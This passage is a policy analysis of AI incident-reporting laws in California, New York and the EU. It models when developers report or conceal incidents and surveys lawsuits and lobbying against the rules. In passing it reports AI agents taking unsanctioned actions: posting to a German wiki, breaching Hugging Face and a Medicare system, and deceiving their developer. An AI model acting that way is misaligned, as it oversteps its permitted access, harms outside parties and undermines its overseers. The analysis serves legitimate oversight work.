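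Lawmakers could reduce this discretion by tying the duty to facts that an engineer can establish quickly. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody was harmed, and would let a company send a simple notice first and a full account later. A factual rule might require a report whenever a model used an outside system in a way its task did not permit. A rule that covered only "unauthorised access" would be too narrow, because anyone could edit the German wiki, so the agents did not need to break in to post there.

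A broader rule would bring in more reports, possibly far too many. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with internet access deliberately switched on and recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. At that rate, 140,000 runs would include about 11,500 with something to report, compared with the four incidents Anthropic has disclosed. No state office could read that many separate reports. The two sets of tests differed in purpose and the access they allowed, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

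Developers could instead list minor events in a quarterly table and file a separate report only when a model affected someone outside the company. They could also log each borderline event they decided not to report, with the reason. Officials could then check a sample of those decisions, including ones about events that never reached the news.

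## When it pays a company to report truthfully

A company that discovers an incident can report it, or say nothing and hope nobody finds out. Money is one of many factors in this choice, and it matters because a law that makes reporting much more expensive than hiding will probably collect poor data. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how current laws perform.

### Reporting compared with hiding

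Let R be the cost of reporting an incident. It includes staff time spent answering the authority's questions, damage to the company's reputation and any lawsuits that follow. Let p be the chance that someone discovers an incident the company has hidden. If that happens, the company bears R anyway, along with a fine F and an extra loss L, such as customers who leave because it hid the incident. Reporting is cheaper when:

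R < p(F + R + L)

Rearranged, this gives the lowest chance of discovery at which reporting pays:

p > R / (F + R + L)

The law sets the maximum for F. Nobody has published good figures for R and L, so the values here are assumptions, with R set at $20 million throughout. If the fine is $1 million and there is no extra loss, reporting pays only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 95 per cent (20/21). If hiding the incident would cost another $100 million in lost business, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent (20/121). If there is no extra loss but the fine is $900 million, which is 3 per cent of a $30 billion turnover, the threshold is about 2 per cent (20/920).

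### What the laws add to the cost of hiding

California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Both states' penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

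Lawmakers in both states considered larger fines. Before its amendment, New York's act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1422*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier California bill with penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The table applies the formula to each maximum, with R at $20 million.

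| Rule | Maximum fine | Reporting pays above this chance of discovery, if L = 0 | The same, if L = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York, first violation | $1 million | 95% | 17% |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 87% | 16% |
| New York before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | 67% | 15% |
| Earlier Californian bill, first violation | $50 million, for a model with a compute cost of $500 million | 29% | 12% |
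| EU | $900 million, for a turnover of $30 billion | 2% | 2% |

In California and New York, the fine has almost no effect on whether reporting pays. Tripling it changes the last column by less than one percentage point. The outcome depends instead on the chance of discovery and on what customers, courts and staff would do afterwards. A hidden incident might involve several violations, for example if the company also made a false public statement and broke its own safety framework. Even three violations at $1 million each would only lower the first figure to 87 per cent.

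The European fine is large enough to deter false reporting even if discovery is unlikely, but the table assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum. The Commission has not yet announced a finding of a breach under these rules, so companies have no past cases from which to estimate a likely fine. If they expected a fine of $90 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 18 per cent for truthful reporting to pay.

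Companies also have less financial reason to report the incidents that matter most. A report that forced a company to delay a major product could easily cost it $200 million. If hiding the incident added a loss (L) of $100 million, reporting in California would pay only if the chance of being found out were above 66 per cent. L would probably be higher for such an incident, but the state's fine would still be capped at $1 million per violation. Fines that rise with a company's turnover, or with its spending on the model, deal with this better than fixed ones.

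### The chance of discovery

Hidden incidents can come to light through employees as well as inspections, as when employees talked to Reuters about the German wiki. If 20 employees know of an incident and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 46 per cent (1 − 0.97^20). Independence is doubtful, because colleagues tend to share a view of whether to speak up, but the example shows why protecting employees may achieve more than tripling a fine.

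California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report serious dangers or violations to certain authorities or managers. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but the legislature removed that protection, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law therefore does less to deter false reporting where contractors do the testing or read the logs.

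Users and victims can also supply evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, mainly to gather more evidence. User reports would also raise p, because a developer could no longer assume that the authority knew only what the developer had filed.

The risk of hiding an incident also depends on how long the Commission has to impose a fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it has five years after the conduct. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends it. If a hidden incident has a 5 per cent chance of coming out each year, the chance of discovery is 23 per cent over five years and 40 per cent over ten. For continuing conduct, the period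 begins only when the conduct stops, and a failure to report may well count as continuing. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

### Lower penalties for those who come forward

So far, F has been the fine for hiding an incident. But an honest report may reveal that the company broke another rule, such as a duty to reduce the model's risks, and the authority may then fine it for that.

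In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how large the discount for self-reporting should be. In their model, people who commit a harmful act can admit it and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and risk a larger sanction s with probability p. They report if r is no larger than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, everyone who commits the act reports it, and the act is no more attractive than before because the expected sanction is unchanged. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have confessed. People who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount.

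If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, someone who reports should pay a tenth of the full penalty. A discount of a quarter or a half would be too small to encourage reporting. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where detection is far from certain, so many systems probably get fewer reports than they could.

For an AI company the discount has to be larger still, because reporting has costs the authority does not control. Suppose an incident reveals a breach of EU rules for which the maximum fine is $900 million, and the Commission would impose the maximum whether or not the company reported the incident. With R at $20 million and L at zero, reporting costs $920 million for certain. Hiding the incident costs the same amount, but only if someone finds out, so the company never gains by reporting. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, hiding has an expected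 cost of $92 million, and the company would gain from reporting only if the fine for companies that report were below $72 million, or 8 per cent of the maximum.

Article 101 of the AI Act does not explicitly reduce fines for companies that report themselves. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments made under a code of practice. It could still treat a company more leniently for coming forward, but the company cannot count on it. The Act's separate list of factors for fines on AI systems, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, does include how the authorities learned of the infringement and whether the company notified them. There seems to be no good reason to give developers of the most capable models less incentive to come forward than a company that sells a recruitment tool.

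Even an explicit promise may be too vague for a company to calculate what it would gain by reporting. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes a regulator's policy that firms which report themselves "can expect us to take these into account when deciding how to respond". A company's lawyers could not use that to estimate how much reporting would reduce a penalty. A published range, such as a reduction of 80 to 95 per cent for a prompt and complete report, would let them make an estimate.

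The reduction in the penalty should also depend on when the company comes forward. Kaplow and Shavell argue that it should be larger the less evidence investigators already have. A developer that reports an incident nobody else has noticed would get most of the reduction, while one that reports the day before a newspaper publishes the story would get little.

Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some people stay silent even under a well-designed scheme. Some underestimate the chance of being caught, some do not realise that what they did was reportable, and some know that detection is especially unlikely in their own case. The last group is a particular worry with AI, because a developer that controls the only logs of an incident knows better than any official how likely it is to be detected.

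### Checking costs money

An authority could raise p to 95 per cent by investigating almost everything, but it would need many staff. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a similar problem in finance, where only the owner of a business knows how much it has earned unless someone pays to check. A standard result of this approach is a contract much like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender pays for a check only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full. A borrower gains nothing by making that claim falsely if it always leads to a check, and the lender saves the cost of checking everyone else.

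For AI reports, this means an authority should spend most of its checking budget on the answers that save a company trouble. A company has little reason to invent a serious incident, but it may have good reason to claim that it had none, or that its model fell just below the compute threshold. California's rules instead require the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, while a company that files nothing triggers no review. Officials need to read incident reports to respond to them, but they would learn more about companies' honesty by checking some of those that have sent none.

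Larger fines reduce the checking needed. In the table, reporting pays under the European maximum if the authority uncovers one in 46 hidden incidents, while under the Californian maximum it would have to uncover 20 in 21. Raising fines appears to be a cheap way to get honest reports, and in Kaplow and Shavell's basic model the best fine for those who stay silent is the largest possible.

Handling reports costs money too. Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting saves money only if pc is greater than (1 − p)d, where p is the chance of discovery, c the cost of an investigation and d the cost of processing a case. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, processing a case must cost less than a ninth of what an investigation costs. An authority can easily meet this condition if reports are few and short, but it could lose the saving if it receives thousands of long ones.

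### When silence gives a company away

Economists have long argued that companies may disclose bad news even when no law requires it, because people assume the worst of those that say nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made versions of this argument in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose five AI developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year, and each can publish its true figure. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 2. The developers with 0 and 1 gain by publishing. Customers then assume the remaining three averaged 3 incidents, so the developer with 2 publishes too. The average for the last two is now 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes, and everyone can work out that the silent one had 4.

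This depends on customers knowing that every developer has a figure to publish. Suppose there are five more developers that never checked their logs and so have nothing to disclose. Customers cannot tell which these are, but assume they also averaged 2 incidents each. The developers with 0, 1 and 2 incidents still publish. Customers now assume that each silent developer had about 2.4 incidents, the average for the five that never checked and the two with 3 and 4. The developers with 3 and 4 look better by staying silent, so the chain stops. A law that required every developer to search its logs and confirm that it had would restart the chain.

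The argument also fails in other circumstances:

- **Publishing is expensive.** A developer with 3 incidents will not publish if doing so costs more than it gains from being distinguished from the one with 4.
- **Nobody can check the figure.** A developer with 4 incidents could then simply claim to have had none.
- **The audience does not notice or care.** Customers who choose a model for its price and abilities may not ask how many incidents its developer has had.
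- **Reports are confidential.** Customers cannot tell who has filed with California or New York, so only officials can draw conclusions from silence.

All of these apply to AI to some degree, which makes it unlikely that market pressure alone would bring out the worst incidents.

### When companies report too much

High fines can also lead to defensive reporting, in which companies protect themselves from blame by filing far more than is useful. The best-known analysis, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) by the economist Előd Takáts, concerns banks, which must report transactions that they suspect of being money laundering. In its model, a government agency relies on these reports to choose whom to investigate. A bank knows more than the agency about how suspicious each transaction is, and risks a fine if it fails to report one that turns out to be criminal. As the fine rises, the bank also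 reports transactions that it considers less suspicious. If it reports everything, the agency learns no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

Suppose that filing a notice of an AI incident costs a company $10,000. The company files whenever the fine for not reporting, multiplied by the chance that the authority later finds the incident and imposes the fine, is more than $10,000. With a fine of $1 million, it reports incidents for which that chance is above 1 per cent, and with a fine of $900 million, it reports those for which the chance is above one in 90,000.

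Now suppose that officials can investigate 100 reports a year. Under the low fine they receive 100, of which eight are serious, and they find all eight. Under the high fine companies hide less, and officials receive 5,000 reports, of which ten are serious. If the reports all look alike and officials pick 100 at random, they will find on average one serious incident every five years, instead of eight a year.

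As evidence for the model, Takáts cites the United States in the early 2000s, when penalties for banks became harsher and the number of suspicious-activity reports rose steeply, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because prosecutors had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and better reporting may have deterred some launderers. Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks for each report, so that they file only when they have real suspicions.

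Several features of a law would produce the same flood of reports in AI, including a large fine for missing a report, a vague definition of what to report, a short deadline and no penalty for filing too much. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* shows that they may also amend a report later, which makes it safer to file first and investigate afterwards. But the fines are small and most reportable incidents must involve actual harm, so a flood is unlikely in New York.

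Defensive reporting is more likely in the EU, because its fines are large and the meaning of "serious" is unsettled. The Code of Practice discourages it by requiring regular updates and a final analysis of causes, which make each report a lot of work. So far the evidence suggests the opposite of defensive reporting, since OpenAI appears to read the definition narrowly. That could change quickly after the first large fine for a missed report. Companies could also use their own models to write the notices, which would remove almost all the work of filing.

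A company can report defensively and conceal at the same time. A developer that lists a serious incident as item 3,412 of a quarterly return complies with the law but avoids most of the attention that makes R high. A fee like the one Takáts proposes would discourage this, but it would also discourage useful reports, so it seems unwise while under-reporting is the greater concern. It would be better to require each company to rank its ten most serious events, and to penalize it for leaving out an event that plainly belonged on the list.

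### Reports improve safety only if they arrive

Reporting is meant to make companies more careful as well as to inform officials. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The seller chooses how open its system is to checks and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Greater openness helps it win the sale, but also helps a regulator prove wrongdoing. In the model, the seller therefore meets the minimum standard of openness exactly, so its paperwork can look complete while its safety work falls short. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

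A duty to report incidents gives the regulator evidence that the seller does not otherwise control. In simplified form, the seller's effort is:

e = (E + μρ) / k

E is the pressure from all other enforcement, and k is how steeply the cost of effort rises. ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a usable form, and μ is the pressure such reports put on the seller. Effort rises until the risk of harm is zero. Because μ is multiplied by ρ, a strict duty adds almost no pressure if few incidents reach the regulator.

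In the paper's numerical example, when customers find it hard to switch supplier and nobody audits the seller, the chance of harm is 37 per cent. Adding a reporting duty with an assumed μ of 0.2 lowers it to 19 per cent if every reportable incident reaches the regulator, but only to 33 per cent if a quarter do. Burnat and Davidson did not calibrate the model to real companies, so these figures only illustrate how it behaves.

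The model's main weakness for this purpose is that it holds ρ fixed, even though companies decide whether to file. If regulators respond to each report more severely, μ rises, but so does R. In the earlier example with a $1 million fine and an extra loss of $100 million, doubling R to $40 million means that reporting pays only if the chance of discovery is above 28 per cent, up from 17 per cent. Companies whose chance of discovery lies between those figures would stop reporting, and the fall in ρ could cancel out the rise in μ. Regulators can avoid this by responding severely to incidents they discover themselves and with restraint to those that companies report.

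European aviation rules have tried to strike this balance. They combine a duty to report incidents with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). The paper contrasts them with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting. AI developers have similar secrets to protect, so requiring them to report more technical detail than officials need will raise R for no benefit.

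### Motives outside the calculation

The simple model treats each company in isolation and counts only costs that follow directly from one incident. Several other motives could change the result.

The first company to report a new kind of incident may look uniquely careless, while the fourth attracts little attention. If R falls from $20 million to $5 million once others have reported, the Californian figure with an extra loss of $100 million drops from 17 to 5 per cent. Anthropic searched its test runs after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and Meta made disclosures later. This fits the pattern, though each company may have had other reasons. An authority can ask every company the same question at once, so that none has to report first.

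AI companies compete hard for researchers, some of whom care deeply about safety and may leave an employer that hides incidents. California also requires large developers to let relevant staff raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns every quarter with directors and officers, leaving out anyone accused of wrongdoing. That would make it harder for senior managers to claim they did not know about an incident.

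For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.1% fall in value is $500 million, far more than the $20 million assumed for R. Investors' reactions may therefore be the strongest reason to stay silent, unless investors would punish a cover-up even more. Insurers could encourage companies to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, so a company that hid an incident might have to pay for the damage itself. It also recommends that governments make disclosure of severe AI incidents mandatory and voluntary reporting easier. But most insurance for harm by AI agents is currently an unpriced part of policies written for other purposes, so insurers still put little pressure on companies to report.

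From 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Companies know that the incidents they report could be used to argue for stricter rules, which may make them less candid. They have already put a lot of effort into shaping the current rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California made significant changes to its bill at the urging of AI developers, and that Governor Hochul then proposed nearly the same text for New York. But a company that wants to keep the rules light may report candidly to show that they work. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how bad the incidents are.

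A compliance team that costs $2 million a year takes 4 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 million, but less than 0.01 per cent at one with sales of $30 billion. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalties do not apply to them, so their F in the model is zero. Unless hiding an incident would bring them some other loss, reporting it is never worthwhile for them, however likely discovery is. A small fine would do little to change this. A short form and a person at the agency who answers questions might do more, because a smaller company is also more likely to miss a report through not knowing that one was due.

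## Legal and political resistance

In the United States, AI companies and their allies have challenged reporting duties in court, lobbied for narrower wording, and tried to move the decision to a friendlier government.

### Compelled speech

Companies argue that mandatory reports are compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. The outcome depends largely on how strictly judges examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive means, so few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. More lenient tests require little more than a reasonable justification.

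In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X Corp., formerly Twitter, successfully challenged a California reporting law on First Amendment grounds. The law, AB 587, required social media companies with annual revenue above $100 million to report how they moderated content. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. According to Tech Policy Press, the judges held that requiring reports on categories of content compelled non-commercial speech and had to survive strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and conceded that part of the law violated the First Amendment, according to *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (Courthouse News, 2025). In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, Goldman (2025) calls the rest of the law "basically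 a smoldering wreck" because enforcing it would invite new challenges.

Those reports covered subjects such as hate speech, where the choice of category is a contested opinion. Counting training operations involves far less opinion, so a duty to report the count should be easier to defend. An assessment of catastrophic risk falls between the two.

The leading AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Bernal found that the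 law probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He rejected the suggestion that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands too much.

xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The appeal appears to be still undecided.

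Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the appeal matters beyond training data. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, and a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's, because even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind courts only in the western states and would be merely persuasive in New York and Illinois.

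Bernal's reasoning applies better to public reports than to confidential ones. In California, incident reports and summaries of internal use go only to officials, so customers cannot use them to compare models. The state would have to defend those reporting requirements on another ground, most obviously public safety.

### Trade secrets and vague wording

xAI also calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret loses its value once its owner has to publish it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming ownership of information it obtained from other people. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were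 already working to comply.

Bernal refused to suspend the law, so the trade-secret claim has not stopped it so far. Transformer expects a ruling against the law on trade-secret grounds to threaten other AI transparency laws less than a ruling on free-speech grounds would. This seems right, because California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

A third claim is that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague. xAI objected that the act does not define "dataset", but Bernal noted that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. A vagueness challenge might be stronger against SB 53. A developer fined for failing to report deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" could point out that SB 53 has no equivalent of AB 2013's list of twelve topics to clarify the phrase.

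### Can a defence law support AI reporting?

Federal agencies can demand information only where Congress has given them the power. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act for that power. A single survey of AI developers fits the act's military purpose fairly easily, since the armed forces buy AI. Quarterly reports that have no end date and include the results of safety tests on commercial products are harder to justify, even if military suppliers may use some of those products.

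There is no leading case on whether existing statutes authorize mandatory AI reporting, because Executive Order 14110 was revoked before any agency issued a final rule that a company could challenge. Courts would defer less to the agency on a future rule, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. A new statute on AI reporting would remove the doubt about the agency's authority.

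### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

Even an agency with clear authority must follow the Paperwork Reduction Act. Before sending out a survey, it normally has to publish a notice, accept comments for 60 days and then obtain approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. It may skip the comment period if following the usual procedure is reasonably likely to cause public harm.

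EIA, the energy statistics agency, used this exception in January 2024 to question cryptocurrency miners, which run large numbers of computers to earn digital currency. Its request to OMB, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), argued that Bitcoin's price had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged mining while a cold snap was straining the grid. EIA estimated that miners used up to 2.2 per cent of the country's electricity, but admitted that it could not quantify the likelihood of harm. It planned to send questions to 82 companies every month for six months and publish the results later that year. It expected each response to take half an hour, or 246 hours in total.

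| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January | EIA requests emergency approval |
| 26 January | OMB approves the survey until 31 July |
| 9 February | EIA proposes to continue the survey for three years and invites comments |
| 22 February | The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sue |
| 23 February | First answers due; a federal court in Texas issues a temporary restraining order |
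| 26 February | EIA withdraws the emergency survey |
| 1 March | The parties settle |
| 7 March | EIA signs the withdrawal of its February notice |

The miners disputed the claim of an emergency, arguing that they are among the first customers to cut their power use in a cold snap, according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). They also alleged that political pressure from outside EIA led to the survey, and cited lawmakers' concerns about cryptocurrency's effect on the climate, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*.

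EIA tried to avoid an order by promising not to enforce the survey before 25 March and to keep any answers separate. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the judge found this insufficient because the promise did not bind the other defendants and the plaintiffs could not enforce it. He also found that the agency's facts fell "far short" of an emergency and that its half-hour estimate for completing the survey was "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". The plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it, which is more than 80 times the estimate, though a first response usually takes longer than later ones.

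The order stopped the collection and required EIA to isolate the answers it already had. Under the settlement (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Notice of Agreement*, 2024), EIA had to destroy those answers and any that arrived later, allow 60 days for comments on a new proposal, and follow the ordinary procedure for any later survey of miners. The government paid $2,199.45 towards the plaintiffs' costs, though Baker McKenzie reports that the plaintiffs paid the government. Neither side admitted fault, and the miners kept the right to challenge a future survey.

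In July 2024 EIA was planning to publish a new proposal within the quarter, according to Utility Dive, but no mandatory survey of miners seems to have followed. The judge never found that EIA lacked the power to question miners. EIA lost because it had claimed an emergency it could not demonstrate and had underestimated the work the survey required, and it ended up with no data.

EIA proceeded more cautiously with data centres in 2026. It told Senator Warren that it ran its pilots under a standing approval that requires answers to be voluntary, so no company could complain of being forced to respond. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters the work was "a data exploration exercise". The agency then opened the proposed national survey, Form EIA-872, to the full 60 days of comments. This approach should be easier to defend in court, but it is much slower. The survey will probably be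 approved at least eleven months after the first pilots, whereas the miners' first answers were due 30 days after EIA asked for permission.

### Changing who makes the rules

A new president could revoke Executive Order 14110, so its opponents did not need to defeat it in court. State laws are harder for the federal government to remove. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

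The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. The task force planned to argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that the order does not itself displace any state law. Congress displaced state laws by statute for airline fares and largely for car emissions, but the task force has to win in court.

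The best-known legal challenge has produced no ruling on reporting requirements. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, which also required developers to disclose how they assessed and reduced that risk. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI called the disclosures compelled speech and argued that the law reached systems anywhere in the country if they affected a single Colorado resident. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing instead that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law in May, before the court had ruled. No federal suit against the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois appears to have followed.

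The interstate-commerce argument is probably weaker against a law that only requires reporting, since a developer can file a report without changing its model. New York's law is more vulnerable to this argument than California's because it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

Political pressure has achieved more than litigation. A Republican bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption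 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the Senate and plans to reintroduce it.

Congress could settle the matter by pre-emption, which means passing a federal law that overrides state ones. Attempts so far have become steadily narrower:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
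- **June 2026.** A bipartisan House draft offered a trade. Large developers would have had to disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
- **July 2026.** The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the state frontier acts.
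- **November 2026.** Representative Trahan proposed to replace that clause with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public better than the federal one would survive.

Floor pre-emption would still lead to disputes. Suppose federal law gave companies seven days to report a broad range of incidents, while a state gave them three days to report a narrow range. The state law would be stricter on timing but weaker on scope, so a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

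### Lobbying over SB 53 and RAISE

Companies have had more success shaping the state acts than overturning them. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's act "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". The changes included a lower maximum fine and the loss of protection for contractors.

It is harder to establish which company asked for which change, but the large developers did not all want the same thing. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, shortly before it passed.

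New York's maximum fines fell to a tenth of their original level, and Governor Hochul wanted a flat $1 million, according to Mondaq. The new definition of an incident probably matters more. The law Hochul signed in December 2025 covered events that created a demonstrably greater risk of critical harm, so the theft of a model's weights could have required a report before anyone was hurt. The March 2026 amendments adopted California's definition, which in most cases requires actual harm.

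### OpenAI's change of position

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the act and, citing Politico, says the company once opposed it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024. SB 53 did not exist until 2025, so this probably refers to SB 1047, the broader bill that OpenAI publicly opposed and the governor vetoed. OpenAI's August 2025 letter showed milder resistance, seeking a way around state duties. "Once opposed" therefore fairly describes the company's attitude to Californian regulation but overstates its known opposition to SB 53.

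The proposal is narrow. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not the German wiki incident, because anyone could edit the wiki, or agents that deceived only their own developer. The published wording asks for monitoring but does not mention reporting to the state. When it was published, OpenAI's security team already had a record of the Medicare breach, which the company did not report to the Australian agency until September.

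OpenAI had supported a stronger law, but California's Attorney General still sued it on 15 November over the cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

OpenAI was also free to refuse to answer Representatives Ryan and Casar's question about similar cases, and Ryan said it did refuse. A letter from individual members has no legal force. Committees can issue subpoenas, and the majority party controls the committees, so Democrats will have that power in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their planned oversight includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Companies that decline to answer letters now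 may therefore have to answer the same questions under oath next year.

### The critics' case

The largest figure in the debate is an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the calculation depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is of almost no use for judging the cost of reporting by a handful of frontier developers.

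Duplication is a better argument. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said that differing definitions and requirements burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from a state altogether. The frontier acts do not cover most small businesses and are largely copied from one another, but a developer could still have to report the same incident to several offices under different deadlines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that Congress could make the rules consistent by matching the strongest state protections. States could also remove much of the duplication by accepting a common form.

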